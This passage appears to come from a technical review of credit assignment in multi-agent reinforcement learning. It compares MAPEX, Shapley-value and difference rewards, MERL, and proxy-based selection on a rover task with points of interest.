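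The ratings are advantages, which measure how much better an action is than what the policy would usually achieve from the same state. Suppose one action has advantages of 2 and −1 on two objectives, another has −1 and 2, and a third has 1 and 1. With equal weights, the combined ratings are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. MAPEX would favor the third action, although neither specialist ranks it first. A selector restricted to the specialists' preferred actions could never choose it, and MAPEX can choose it only if it appears in the stored data.

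MAPEX uses the same weights for the whole policy, so it still can't give gathering more weight in one place and approaching a POI more weight in another. So far, Thakar has tested it only with single agents, in simulations of a hopping robot and a walking robot. It matched established methods with far fewer new samples, but he gives two inconsistent figures for the reduction. A reduction of "three orders of magnitude" leaves 0.1 percent of the samples, while the text also gives 0.001 percent. Neither figure includes the samples used to train the specialists. He proposes extending MAPEX to teams by training specialists on one sparse objective at a time, blending them, and then improving the result with D_MO. Under tight coupling, those specialists would still need some way to get their first reward.

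### Other recent uses of local credit

*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) starts from the agents' own rewards and a graph of how agents affect one another, so it has no single team score to divide up. It criticizes earlier work that trains on local rewards alongside a sparse team reward for needing hand-designed rewards and having to solve two problems at once. That criticism also applies to MERL. But starting from local rewards makes most sense when together they express what the designer wants, which "go to POI" does not do under tight coupling.

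*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses the Shapley value to split a team's result among its agents, and uses the shares to train teams of language models. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the result when it joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could have joined. Agents that contribute equally get equal shares, agents that contribute nothing get nothing, and the shares add up to the whole result.

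The rover task shows what this would change under tight coupling. Suppose four rovers are 2 units from a POI worth 6 that needs three of them, so G is 3. D is 0 for each rover because any one of them is replaceable. Each is the decisive third arrival in a quarter of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.75. Suppose two other rovers are waiting 2 units from a POI worth 4 that also needs three. If one of the four joined them at the same distance, G would rise from 3 to 5, but that rover's Shapley value would fall to about 0.67. The Shapley value would therefore favor staying, even though it divides credit fairly, while D would rise from 0 to 2 and favor the better move. Like D, the Shapley value is 0 for a rover waiting alone.

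### What each method needs from its proxies

Alignment selection depends heavily on the designer's list of sub-policies. MERL can work with a proxy that points to the wrong POI, as long as training on it teaches a skill that evolution can redirect. It can also produce behavior the designer didn't list, such as waiting for teammates, because evolution changes the network that controls movement. MERL is therefore more promising when the designer has only one or two rough proxies.

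Selection should do better than MERL when the designer can supply good sub-policies that conflict with one another. A MERL network has to store every behavior in the same weights, so training on one proxy may damage behavior that another part of the task needs. Selection also has an advantage when G changes, because its sub-policies remain usable, while MERL has to evolve its teams again. Sachdeva and colleagues argue that MERL also does poorly on tasks with a fixed order. However, these tasks favor learned selectors such as MADyS more than one-step alignment scores.

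Fitness critics need a few early successes to learn from, but no hand-written proxy. If these successes are too rare, a curriculum could supply them, or a program could place rovers directly in useful positions, as it does when it builds a table of alignments. Novelty rewards suit a designer who doesn't know which skills will matter, as long as simple observations can distinguish the places worth exploring. When one or two rovers are enough for a POI, the 2023 results favor heading for the nearest POI.
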